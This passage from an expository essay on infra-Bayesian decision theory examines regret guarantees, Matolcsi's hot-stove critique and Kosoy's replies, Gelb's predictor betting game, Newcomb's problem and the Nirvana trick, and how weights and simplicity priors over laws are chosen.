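Laws with states can do better. For the square-free sequence, consider the law that every bit whose index is divisible by 4 or 9 is 0, while Murphy chooses the rest. Let f be the share of places that the law leaves free, d the share of 1s in the actual sequence, and y the share of rounds in which the agent plays Y when it sees that sequence. The best policy under the law is always to play X, and Murphy then puts a 1 in every free place, for a loss of 10f per round. Against the flawed agent, Murphy also has the option of producing the actual sequence,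 for a loss of 10d + y. Therefore

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;(10d+y)-10f$$

and if the regret tends to zero, y can't stay above 10(f − d).

A quarter of all numbers are divisible by 4, a ninth by 9, and one in 36 by both, so f is 1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36, which is 2/3. The share of square-free numbers is 6/π², or about 0.608, which is 0.059 lower, so y can be at most 0.59. If an agent played Y in every round, Murphy would have a reason to produce the square-free sequence, and the agent's regret under the law would stay well above zero.

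| Indices where the law requires a 0 | Places left free | Gap to 6/π² | Most often the agent can play Y | Places before the pattern repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 0.750 | 0.142 | Every round | 4 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 0.667 | 0.059 | 59% of rounds | 36 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 0.640 | 0.032 | 32% of rounds | 900 |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 0.627 | 0.019 | 19% of rounds | 44,100 |

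So the law Matolcsi chose rules out the complete failure, but the agent can still play the worse action more than half the time. More detailed laws tighten the limit but are much more complex. The quantity 10(f − d) is how much better the agent's environment is than the law guarantees. An agent with low regret can forgo at most that amount.

The same thing happens in pure forecasting. Suppose a learner guesses each bit, loses 1 for every error, and knows only that every fourth bit is 0. Murphy knows the learner's guesses in advance and can make every guess on the other bits wrong, so the learner can guarantee being right only a quarter of the time. If bit n is 1 when n is square-free and 0 otherwise, a learner that always guesses 1 is right 61 percent of the time. It exceeds the guarantee even though it gets every fourth bit wrong forever.

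Matolcsi wanted a proof that the learner gets the fourth bits right. Kosoy replied that we shouldn't always expect this, because a wrong guess at one place might make other bits easier to guess, through a physical or purely logical connection. She thinks the agent should be judged on how well it does overall. That is a good reason not to require a correct guess in every possible world, but in this example the guesses affect nothing, and a learner that guessed 0 at every fourth place and 1 elsewhere would be right 86 percent of the time. The guarantee therefore allows the learner to miss a pattern in a quarter of the bits, even though using it would improve the learner's results by its own measure of success.

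### Good luck and the stove

Suppose a burn is a loss of 1 and a wet day is a loss of 10, and the agent's only law is that touching the stove always causes a burn, while anything else may happen. The best policy is never to touch the stove. Murphy makes every day wet, so the agent is guaranteed only an average loss of at most 10 per day. If it actually rains on 80 percent of days, the agent can burn its hand every day and still meet that guarantee, with an average loss of 9.

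Matolcsi tells this as a story about an agent that believes an evil deity runs the world. The agent expects rain and a stubbed toe. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to lure it to the stove, so it stays away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so that trick can't explain them. The agent has no plan for such a day and decides it "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove".

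The agent still knows that stoves burn. But Murphy would never choose a history this pleasant, so what the agent does after it doesn't affect its worst case, and a requirement on the worst case alone permits any action there. Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem arises only when the unexplained good luck is large. An agent with a law that explains most of the dry days would treat the few unexplained ones as a possible trick and leave the stove alone.

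An infra-Bayesian agent that chooses the best policy for a prior over laws can also fall for the Morse messages if the prior is contrived. It reasons that Murphy would just send 1s if he controlled the bits freely, so only a law that compels him to send the message and keep the promise can explain what it sees.

### A limit on everything else

The best fix Matolcsi had heard of is to add laws under which the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per day, for many values of c. In the example, everything else causes a loss of 8 per day. Low regret under the law with c = 8.1 would limit the agent to touching the stove on 10 percent of days, and more closely spaced values of c would lower that limit further.

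His objection is that the law has to specify a period for the average. The period can be fixed, as in a law that requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. But if good and bad observations come in longer and longer runs, as in the doubling coin sequence, every law of this kind eventually fails and stops protecting the agent. A law about the average over the whole infinite future doesn't protect the agent either. Any finite run of disasters is compatible with a good long-run average, and credal sets are closed by definition, so a set that contains all those histories must also contain the one in which the disasters never stop.

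That leaves an average over the agent's own discounted lifetime. Matolcsi rejects this because such a law would depend on γ. For a class to be learnable, each law has to stay the same as the agent's lifespan grows, so that any fixed period of testing eventually takes up only a small share of its life. He imagines a law under which the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. An agent with a lifespan of 10,000 rounds would need 5,000 burns to test it, and a longer-lived agent would need proportionately more. The test ruins much of the agent's life if the law is false, but an agent that skips it misses a fortune if the law is true.

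The example proves that some laws that depend on γ can't be learned, but a law that limits lifetime losses isn't necessarily one of them. An agent that never touches the stove has zero regret under the law "the stove burns, and losses from everything else total at most c over a lifetime", whatever c is. The definition of learnability would have to allow laws that change with γ, and someone would have to work out which of them are safe to allow.

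A law can also avoid γ by saying that from some day onwards, the average cost per day since the beginning never exceeds c. This constrains every finite history, so its set can be closed. If wet and dry spells last 1 day, 2 days, 3 days and so on, every law with a fixed period fails. But the average since the beginning tends to 5, and a law with c slightly above 5 keeps the agent away from the stove on most days. This doesn't work if the spells double in length, because the average then keeps returning to about 6.7 and c must be at least that high. The discounted average stays close to 5, so the unexplained good luck is about 1.7 per day, which is more than the cost of a burn. A law about the average since the beginning also needs an unlimited running total, so Kosoy's learnability theorem for laws with finitely many states doesn't cover it.

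### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy replied in the comments on Matolcsi's essay that Matolcsi had misdescribed the agent's motive. The agent would touch the stove to test hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without such exploration. Exploring looks foolish when the example is a stove, but early chemists may have looked foolish too, and their experiments led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics.

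Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring, having already burned its hand many times, and that it lost its guarantee because of unrelated good luck. He is right about the guarantee. Exploration accounts for perhaps 100 burns in 10,000 rounds, but in the example above the agent could burn its hand in all 10,000 and still have low regret.

Kosoy then agreed that a regret bound doesn't imply that the agent will keep off the stove, but pointed to the algorithms that satisfy such bounds. A natural one resembles UCB, a standard method for slot machines that favours options which might still turn out well. Every so often, it picks a law that is plausible given the evidence and follows the best policy for that law. It would have no reason to touch the stove unless the best policy for some plausible law involved doing so. This is a strong reply in practice, and it fits the example of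 the gambler who tried the more valuable law first. However, it assumes that the algorithm picks a reasonable policy when a law has several best ones.

To make "reasonable" precise, Kosoy proposed calling a policy robustly optimal if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise disturbs the law. She suggested requiring agents to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, or for laws ever closer to it, but later withdrew this because two laws can be true at once and recommend different policies.

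She illustrated the difficulty with a simple game version of the hot stove. Observation p carries no loss and observation q a loss of 1, while action a carries no loss and action b a loss of 0.1. Under the law that allows anything, always playing a is optimal. Playing b after every p and a otherwise is also optimal, because Murphy would have to give up a loss of 1 to cause a loss of 0.1. But if noise produces p in 1 percent of rounds, the second policy loses an extra 0.001 per round, so only the first is robustly optimal.

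But suppose that, after a p, playing b brings another p. This is a stricter version of the same law, under which the second policy can be robustly optimal. Kosoy considered requiring only that the agent converge to a robustly optimal policy for some stricter version of a true law. That requirement would again allow the behaviour it was meant to exclude, since the stricter version needn't be true.

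Her partial solution was the law that the environment is oblivious, meaning that nothing the agent does affects what it observes. No stricter version of this law gives the agent a reason to play b. "The stove burns" doesn't include this kind of assumption, but a person who avoids stoves also assumes that touching one won't improve the weather. Adding the assumption to the agent's law isn't enough, because Murphy would still choose q every time and the agent's behaviour after p would still not affect its regret. The agent must also satisfy the robustness requirement, and Kosoy was unsure whether agents always can.

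To express obliviousness in a law with states, she would have to limit what Murphy can see. She guessed that the requirement is consistent if the agent can toss coins that Murphy can't observe, but hidden coins would interfere with how the theory treats predictors that anticipate the agent. She also wondered whether advanced agents should sometimes choose an action that looks worse in every case, if agents who reason alike also choose alike.

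She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because with a rich enough prior it can never be sure that touching has no hidden benefit. An agent with a perfect model could stop, but it would also never be pleasantly surprised. The claim about the perfect model is clearly right, because f then equals d and no good luck is left unexplained. The claim about the rich prior justifies rare tests, but not a habit of touching the stove after every piece of good luck.

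### What the class would have to contain

Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory, but that its agents probably need a very broad class of very detailed laws. He doubted that theory could do much to identify which classes are both detailed enough and small enough for an agent to hold.

Kosoy was more optimistic. She considered it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists. She thought a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation "almost" works, but the obstacle is that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. She also took the success of deep learning across many domains as a sign that simple algorithms can exploit some such prior, and she pointed out that agents could represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do.

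Deep learning provides evidence, but only indirectly, since a network can do well in many domains without holding anything like a list of laws. The computational obstacle is significant for a theory of agents with limited computing power, because a prior that works only if hard problems become easy is of little use to them.

The later regret bounds for laws don't settle the matter, because an agent with zero regret can still waste unexplained good luck. Kosoy has sketched a toy theorem in which selection in complex environments without traps reliably produces agents that learn. A full version might explain why flaws like the square-free one are rare in practice, which a regret bound can't do. Matolcsi complained that the theory had few results of interest to outsiders. Kosoy replied that theorems about slot machines may be steps towards regret bounds strong enough to be evidence that an algorithm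 is close to general intelligence.

In the stove example, a stronger bound would have to cover a richer class that includes laws about rain, coins and everything else the agent cares about. Two agents can both know that the stove burns and have equally low regret, but only the one that also has a good law about the weather is guaranteed not to burn its hand every day.

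## A bet in which a predictor chooses the question

Brittany Gelb argues against Bayesianism with a bet in which the agent has a real opponent, unlike in the stove example, where nobody was choosing the weather to hurt the agent. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega asks one of the questions, and the agent may bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows both answers and how the agent would bet on each question.

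Gelb's Bayesian, Bob, treats the choice of question as unrelated to the answers. Whichever question he hears, he expects to gain 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, so he bets. If he would answer yes to both questions, Omega asks one whose correct answer is no whenever there is one.

| Answers to A and B | Probability | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | A | +$1.10 |
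| Yes, no | 1/4 | B | −$1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | A | −$1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | A | −$1 |

Bob wins only when he is right on both questions, so his true expectation per round is

$$\tfrac14\times 1.10-\tfrac34\times 1=-0.475$$

### The credal set of an agent who declines

Gelb's infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, agrees with Bob about the answers but makes no claim about how Omega chooses. If a and b are the two answers and q is the question asked, her credal set is

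$$C=\Big\{\mu:\ \sum_{q}\mu(a,b,q)=\tfrac14\ \text{ for each pair }(a,b)\Big\}$$

The four free numbers in C are the probabilities that Omega asks A in each row of the table. Bob's belief is the member of C in which all four are 1/2, and the table is the member in which they are 1, 0, 1 and 1.

Murphy can pick a member of C after seeing Ingrid's whole plan, so the set allows for a predictor without describing one. If she plans to bet on both questions, only one of the four possible pairs of answers makes both bets right, whichever sides she takes. For the other three, Murphy asks a question she gets wrong. If she plans to bet only on A, Murphy asks A when that bet would be wrong and B when it would be right.

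| Plan | Expected gain if Omega picks at random | Worst case over C |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on both questions | +0.05 | −0.475 |
| Bet on one and refuse the other | +0.025 | −0.50 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Ingrid therefore refuses the bet. The priors in her set are the same where she has a model, but they vary freely over Omega's choice, which she can't model completely because it depends on a prediction of her. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described being predicted as a special case of non-realizability.

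The fixed part of C also affects what Ingrid does. If a win paid $4, she would bet on both questions, with a worst case of 1/4 × 4 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.25 dollars. An agent that left the answers open as well would refuse however much a win paid, because Murphy could then make every bet lose. A narrower set could change her decision in the original game. If she assumed that Omega picks the question at random except in a share s of rounds, her worst case would be 0.05 − 0.525s dollars, and she would bet if s were below about 9.5 percent. But nothing in the description of the game supports such a limit, just as nothing at Ellsberg's urn supported an interval narrower than 0 to 2/3.

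Ingrid's refusal depends on Omega being able to foresee each bet. If she could toss a fair coin that Omega couldn't predict, and bet yes on heads and no on tails, she would win half the time whatever the question and gain 5 cents a round on average. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out by considering only deterministic policies. An agent may still consult a random number generator, but they treat the generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or others may be able to read it. The bet would be worthwhile only if the generator kept Ingrid's chance of winning above 1/2.1, or 47.6 percent.

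### Whether the bet defeats Bayesianism

Bob loses because of a particular belief that a Bayesian need not hold. If he thought it more than 9.5 percent likely that Omega was choosing against him, he would refuse the bet too. When Kosoy posted an earlier version of the argument, a reader similarly replied that an offer to bet is evidence that the other side expects to profit.

Bob can't assume just any link between questions and answers, though. Suppose he thinks Omega follows the first table no matter how he bets. If he heard B, he would conclude that the answer is no, and if he heard A, he would think no was twice as likely as yes. So he would bet on no each time and expect to gain 57.5 cents a round. But Omega would foresee this and ask different questions.

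More generally, suppose that Bob's probabilities for the answer don't depend on how he bets. Once he has heard the question, the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1, so at least one answer has a probability of at least 1/2, and a bet on it is worth at least 5 cents to him. Kosoy's version relies on the fact that a Bayesian who can choose which side of a bet to take will always find one that seems acceptable. To refuse, Bob has to believe that he would probably be wrong if he said yes and would probably be wrong if he said no.

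Gelb finds this an odd causal structure for Bob to believe in. But Bob only has to believe that his bet affects which question he hears, through Omega's forecast, and not that it changes the answer, which would be odd. A Bayesian can believe this without contradiction, and if he compares whole plans in advance, as Ingrid does, he will refuse.

The argument is therefore more effective against causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. The answer is already settled when Bob hears the question, so a causal reasoner considers only which bet would match it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a similar problem that critics use against causal decision theory, the "adversarial offer" of Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted she would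 not take. She can't think that both boxes are more than 50 percent likely to be the one he predicted, so at least one seems to be worth $1.50 or more. But if the seller predicts correctly, the box she buys is empty.

Repeated losses can also teach a Bayesian to stop, depending on what she is trying to learn. If she only forecasts the answers, she is in the same position as the coin forecaster facing the contrary machine. After losing on yes, she turns to no and loses on that. But suppose she instead uses Laplace's rule to forecast whether her bets will win. After w wins in n bets, she keeps betting as long as

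$$2.1\times\frac{w+1}{n+2}\ \ge\ 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 2.1\,w-n\ \ge\ -0.1$$

The quantity 2.1w − n is exactly her total winnings in dollars. She therefore bets only while she is at most 10 cents behind, and she can never end up more than $1.10 behind, whatever Omega does. Her assumption about a constant chance may be false, but it protects her here. (It also makes her overcautious. In an honest quiz, she would give up for good if she lost the first bet.)

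A Bayesian could also toss a coin that Omega can't foresee, but if she believes that Omega picks at random, she has no reason to, because always saying yes, always saying no and tossing a coin are all worth 5 cents to her. Only the coin toss is still worth 5 cents against a predictor. Kosoy points out that the maxmin rule selects the coin toss if it allows private coins, while expected utility leaves the three options tied.

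The bet therefore proves that a Bayesian is safe only if her hypotheses already include a suitable link between her bets and their results, not that every Bayesian loses. Ingrid needs only the odds of the answers, but as a result she also turns down an honest quiz and forgoes 5 cents a round. To avoid that loss, she would have to add a law under which her bets win at least half the time, and test it first as the gambler tested law A.

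"Dutch book" is a misleading name for what happens to Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss, but Bob's loss is never certain. He wins a quarter of his bets on average, so his chance of being ahead is 8 percent after ten rounds and below one in a million after a hundred.

The more important difference is that in the standard argument, the agent's prices violate the laws of probability, and a bookmaker can exploit this without knowing anything the agent doesn't. Bob's probabilities are consistent, and Omega beats him by knowing the answers and his bets, so Bob's losses are evidence of a bad model of his opponent. Similarly, anyone who has already seen a coin land can take money from a person who offers even odds on both sides, but that doesn't make the person's belief in a fair coin incoherent.

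### Newcomb's problem as a set of environments

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines the prize instead of the question. In the version in Thomas Larson's *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* (2022), an open box holds $1, and a closed box holds $100 if the predictor, Omega, predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. Omega is always right, so agents who take only the closed box leave with $100 and agents who take both leave with $1, even though taking both adds $1 whatever the closed box contains.

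Causal decision theory recommends taking both, while evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because it judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action.

Larson writes the problem as a set of two environments, one for each prediction. With this set alone, the agent would take both boxes, because Murphy would choose the environment with the empty box, where taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1. The Nirvana trick, which Diffractor and Vanessa introduced in 2020, changes this by giving the agent infinite utility if it ever acts against the prediction built into the environment.

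| Agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 100 | ∞ (instead of 0) | 100 |
| Both boxes | ∞ (instead of 101) | 1 | 1 |

Murphy never chooses an environment that gives the agent infinite utility. That leaves only environments where the prediction is correct, so the agent takes one box. This works only if policies are deterministic. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected utility would be infinite in both environments.

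One of Larson's readers objected that this amounts to evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. Larson agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem but said they differ in others, such as counterfactual mugging. In Kosoy's version of that problem, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $1 million if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950. An evidential reasoner who sees heads refuses to pay, while an infra-Bayesian agent pays because it follows the policy that was better before the toss.

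A reader of another post raised a more basic objection: if the modeller assigns infinite utility by hand to the cases she wants to exclude, she could just cross them out, and the theory only gives back what she put in. Kosoy replied that later versions of the theory don't need the trick. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* sets out one that allows probabilities to add up to less than 1 and treats the missing part as the probability of a contradiction. A branch in which the agent acts against the prediction then has probability zero and adds nothing to the agent's expected loss, so Murphy gains nothing by choosing it. Appel has written that what began as a "weird hack" now follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

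This answers the complaint about the infinite utility but only part of the objection. The modeller still chooses the environments in the set and tells the agent that wrong predictions are impossible. That is fair, because a perfect predictor is part of the problem, but it makes the agent's choice of one box weak evidence for the theory. In Gelb's formalism, the law for Newcomb's problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box yields the large prize, and a Bayesian could hold that environment as a hypothesis.

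Kosoy considers the trick a detail. She thinks the usual debate is unrealistic because it assumes that the agent already knows how the world works. She prefers to test whether an agent learns to earn the best available reward when it plays such games repeatedly. By her account, ordinary reinforcement learners pass this test in Newcomb's original problem but fail it in some similar games, while infra-Bayesian learners provably pass it under a condition called pseudocausality. The case for infra-Bayesianism must therefore rest on those other games. Her guarantee also requires that the learner's hypothesis class contain the right law.

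The simulation by Aryal and colleagues doesn't test convergence, because they gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They put $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one, and the agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent.

Pseudocausality means, roughly, that what happens can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. One version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates it. Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega predicts that the agent would take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never faces a full box and can't contradict the prediction. The most the agent can guarantee is $1, by taking both boxes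 when the second is empty, and the maxmin rule ranks taking one box and taking both equally when the second is full.

A little noise can restore the right answer if the game repeats. Suppose Omega fills the box 1 percent of the time even when it predicts that the agent would take both. An agent that would take only the full box then has a 1 percent chance of contradicting that prediction in each round. In Gelb's formalism, Murphy can maintain the false prediction for 500 rounds only on a branch with less than 1 percent of the original probability, which hardly hurts the agent.

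Kosoy leans towards thinking that we shouldn't expect the agent to succeed when there is no noise. A learner that sees something its hypothesis rules out should discard the hypothesis rather than keep following the policy that was best under it. The objector replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems despite this difficulty. Kosoy answered that an impossibility theorem probably exists, but she didn't offer a proof.

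## What the cases share, and whether choosing laws is less arbitrary than choosing priors

In all seven cases, something fixes a constraint, and the credal set contains every probability distribution that satisfies it, much as Walley's natural extension contains every distribution consistent with an agent's prices.

| Case | What fixes the set | What the set leaves free | What the modeller still chooses |
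|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn | The announced number of red balls | The share of black, from 0 to 2/3 | Whether to narrow that interval |
| Doubling runs of coin flips | The limit points of the frequency of heads | Each single flip | Whether to count heads or repeats |
| Matching pennies | The rules of the game | The opponent's strategy | Which regularities in the opponent's play to consider |
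| Zeros at even places | The rule for even places | Every odd bit | Which other rules to list |
| Slot machines | A lowest chance of a payout for one arm | The other arm, and any odds above the limit | Which laws to list, and whether to combine them |
| The hot stove | The fact that touching it burns | The weather and everything else | How detailed to make the laws about everything else |
| Omega's bet | The odds of the answers | Omega's choice of question | Whether to add a law under which the quiz is honest |

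In every row, the last column lists something the modeller still has to choose. These choices differ somewhat from the two farmers' choice of interval, which the maxmin rule treats as part of their preferences, because a law is a claim about the world and can be false. Suppose a farmer adopts the law that every season has at least a 0.35 chance of being wet. If only 20 of the next 100 seasons are wet, she should give the law up, because the probability of so few wet seasons would be at most about one in a thousand if the law were true.

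A reader of the 2020 posts complained that the sets seemed to rationalise an agent's behaviour instead of following from the facts. Kosoy answered that a credal set is a claim that the true distribution lies inside it. She read the generalised sets, which attach two numbers to each distribution, more loosely, as saying that the guarantee depends on the true distribution.

### One true law instead of a true environment

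To have a general guarantee, a Bayesian learner needs the true environment in her class, while an infra-Bayesian learner needs only one true and informative law. The gambler at the slot machines had two laws. Under A, arm 1 pays with a chance of at least 0.6, and under B, arm 2 pays with a chance of at least 0.4. If A is true, she can secure about 60 cents a round however complicated the casino's odds are, and the only harm from false laws on her list is the time she spends testing them.

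Kosoy therefore rejects describing infra-Bayesianism as planning for the worst case. An agent that planned this way would have to allow for a stroke in the next few seconds. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a law that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, learn that the law holds, and plan accordingly. Kosoy writes that the agent assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compares this to logic, in that the agent considers the worst model of what it knows and so makes every gain it can prove.

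"Unknowable" is too strong, though. The gambler who considers only A and B stays with arm 1 at 0.6 even if arm 2 pays with a fixed probability of 0.9, which she could have learned from a few dozen pulls. The worst case applies to whatever her laws leave open, and some of that may be open only because she never thought of the right law.

Infra-Bayesianism has a better answer to why A's limit is 0.6 and not 0.59, because the gambler can list both. Suppose she lists 200 laws, one for each arm at every limit from 0.01 to 1.00. The highest limit that is true of an arm is a fact about the casino, and her learning algorithm looks for it by trying the most valuable laws first. The earlier bound for a finite list of laws puts her shortfall at no more than about 5 cents a round over a million rounds, and the gaps between the limits add at most another cent. She no longer has to pick an end point, as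 she did with Ellsberg's urn. This doesn't help a farmer who must commit her field for a single season, because she has no earlier rounds in which to test anything.

### The law that allows everything

It is easy to find a true law, because the law that allows everything is always true. At the slot machines it is also useless. Murphy can make both arms pay nothing, so the maxmin rule ranks every policy equally. (The law has some use when an action carries a sure cost, as in Matolcsi's first game.)

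Many other laws lie between this one and a full description of the casino, and the gambler's guarantee depends on which of them she lists. Suppose arm 1 pays with probability 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, while arm 2 pays with probability 0.8 in odd rounds and 0.4 in even rounds. Every law in the following table is then true.

| Best law on the gambler's list | What she can secure per round |
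|---|---|
| Anything may happen | 0 |
| B: arm 2 pays with a chance of at least 0.4 | 0.40 |
| A: arm 1 pays with a chance of at least 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Arm 2 pays with at least 0.8 in odd rounds, arm 1 with at least 0.9 in even rounds | 0.85 |

All four gamblers follow the maxmin rule with sets that contain the truth. Neither the rule nor the fact that the casino is too complex to model is a reason to consider odd and even rounds separately.

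Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem that makes the point more general, although she offered it in the theory's favour. It concerns a series of requirements on a policy, each stronger than the one before. Each requirement sets a minimum expected utility for every environment. Under mild assumptions, some law exists for which the optimal policy meets the strongest requirement in the series that some policy can meet. If the theorem is correct, a designer can express almost any desired guarantee as a law. But then the worst-case rule doesn't determine which guarantee to aim for, and the designer makes that choice by choosing the laws.

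An agent can give the law that allows everything a large weight and still act sensibly. Suppose the gambler may pull only once and gives A a weight of 0.03, B a weight of 0.01 and the law that allows everything the remaining 0.96. Arm 1 is then worth 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 and arm 2 is worth 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. She prefers arm 1, as she would with weights of 0.75 on A, 0.25 on B and no other law. Appel made the same point to a reader who worried about a meteor crashing through the ceiling. If an agent gives a probability of 5 percent to "anything could happen", all the agent's actions get the same score under that hypothesis, so it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers.

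It drops out only if no action has a guarantee of its own. If someone offers the gambler 5 cents to walk away, she gets the 5 cents under every law. She will then pull arm 1 only if A has a weight above 1/12, so a weight of 0.03 is too low. The reader similarly objected that an agent worried about the meteor would spend its time on tearful goodbyes. Appel replied that such actions gain little compared with what is at stake under the other hypotheses, so the agent would take them only if doing so gave up little, as with phoning one's parents. That reply is reasonable when the meteor has a small weight, but an agent whose other laws all have small weights will be very cautious.

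### Weights on laws and the set they produce

Now let A have weight w and B the remaining 1 − w. For a single pull, each arm is worth something only under the law that constrains it:

$$\text{arm 1: } 0.6\,w\qquad\qquad \text{arm 2: } 0.4\,(1-w)$$

The two are equal at w = 0.4. A gambler with a weight of 0.39 on A pulls arm 2, and one with a weight of 0.41 pulls arm 1. For a single decision, the weights are therefore as arbitrary as any prior, and two people with the same laws can disagree without either being able to give a reason.

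The weights also turn the two laws into one. For each policy π, the combined credal set contains the weighted averages of their members:

$$\Lambda_w(\pi)=\{\,w\mu+(1-w)\nu:\ \mu\in\Lambda_A(\pi),\ \nu\in\Lambda_B(\pi)\,\}$$

Murphy can choose μ and ν separately, so the lowest expectation over the combined set is the weighted average of the two lowest expectations:

$$\min_{\rho\in\Lambda_w(\pi)}E_\rho[U]\;=\;w\min_{\mu\in\Lambda_A(\pi)}E_\mu[U]\;+\;(1-w)\min_{\nu\in\Lambda_B(\pi)}E_\nu[U]$$

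An agent with a prior over laws is thus an ordinary maxmin agent with one particular set. Aryal and colleagues use this operation to build their agent's beliefs. They also use a "Knightian mixture", which pools the members of several sets without weighting them. The table compares these with the case where the gambler is sure that both laws hold.

| How the gambler combines A and B | Lowest chance for arm 1 | Lowest chance for arm 2 | Her choice for one pull |
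|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | 0.60 | 0.40 | Arm 1 |
| Weight of 1/2 on each | 0.30 | 0.20 | Arm 1 |
| Weight of 1/4 on A, 3/4 on B | 0.15 | 0.30 | Arm 2 |
| At least one is true, no weights | 0 | 0 | Either |

Arm 1's lowest chance in the second row, 0.30, follows from the laws and the weights, so nobody had to judge it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem gives no such derivation, since any closed convex set of priors satisfies their axioms.

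Another gambler could reach the same limits with a single law under which arm 1 pays with a chance of at least 0.3 and arm 2 with a chance of at least 0.2. For one pull, nothing distinguishes her from the gambler with equal weights on A and B. In a long game, the single law guarantees her only 0.3 a round, while the gambler with two laws can test A and fall back on B if it fails, a strategy worth nearly 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 a round. Their credal sets over whole histories differ because if A is true in the early rounds, it remains true later. How the agent divides its beliefs into laws therefore matters, even when the division doesn't affect its next choice.

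Learning makes the weights less important. In the slot-machine case, a policy that tested A first had an average regret of at most some small r under both laws. The policy with the best weighted value must do at least as well on the weighted average, so

$$w\,\mathrm{Reg}_A+(1-w)\,\mathrm{Reg}_B\le r,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_A\le\frac{r}{w}$$

| Weight on A | Regret under A, 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | 100,000,000 rounds |
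|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At most 0.06 | At most 0.007 | At most 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | At most 0.30 | At most 0.04 | At most 0.004 |
| 0.01 | No useful limit | At most 0.37 | At most 0.04 |

For any positive weight, the limit tends to zero as the game gets longer. Two gamblers who disagree about w will therefore both end up with about 60 cents a round if A is true, though with a very low weight this may take longer than a lifetime. The same argument works for every learnable countable class if each law has positive weight.

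Bayesian priors wash out in much the same way when the true environment is in the class. So the advantage of laws is that the list needs to include only a true and useful constraint rather than a full description of the environment, not that the weights are less arbitrary.

A reader asked Kosoy how she could justify ordinary probabilities for laws when she refused them for everything that a law leaves open. She replied that the weights are optional. Her papers prove bounds that hold equally for every law in a class, and an agent could also use a set of priors over laws. However, such uniform bounds usually require a limit on the laws' complexity. Without a limit, some laws must take longer to learn than others, and weights can give priority to the simpler ones.

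### Simplicity, and the language that measures it

A simplicity prior gives a law whose shortest description takes ℓ bits a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff induction does the same for complete hypotheses, and its defenders often justify it by saying we live in a simple universe. Kosoy objects that no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so a simple universe can't contain an agent that uses it. Such a universe might contain an agent that runs a version that needs only limited computing power. But that agent would need a universe that is simple and also takes little computing power to simulate, and she considers this assumption false.

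A simplicity prior over laws needs a weaker assumption: that the universe has some simple regularities that an agent can exploit with little computation. This is much easier to believe. People predicted eclipses long before they could model the weather. But these regularities may not cover what the agent cares about, and an agent with low regret can still waste any good luck that its laws don't explain, as in the hot stove case.

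The description length of a law also depends on the language. Suppose one gambler's language expresses A in 10 bits and B in 12. A's weight is then four times B's, so w is 0.8 and she pulls arm 1. In another gambler's language, A takes 11 bits and B takes 10, so w is 1/3 and she pulls arm 2. Both gamblers prefer simple laws, but they pull different arms because the description lengths differ by a few bits between their languages.

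Such disagreements are bounded. If a program of c bits translates one language into another, no law's description grows by more than c bits, and no law's weight falls by more than a factor of 2^c. For a translator of 100 bits, this factor is about 10^30, which makes the bound r/w on regret useless for a game of any realistic length. But r/w is a crude bound. In Appel and Kosoy's forecasting method, a list a thousand times longer raises the bound on the total conflict with a true law by only about 7. A good algorithm can thus work with a clumsy language to some extent, at least when forecasting. Solomonoff induction depends on the language in the same way, so this dependence isn't an objection to laws in particular, but using laws doesn't remove it.

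Kosoy has suggested another source for the prior. One could start with a simplicity prior over complete environments, whether or not anyone can compute with it, and replace each environment with a manageable law that describes it more coarsely. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the overview of Gelb's series of posts, mentions such a construction for processes that move between states. The agent groups the states together and leaves the detailed dynamics within each group unspecified, but still has performance guarantees for the full process.

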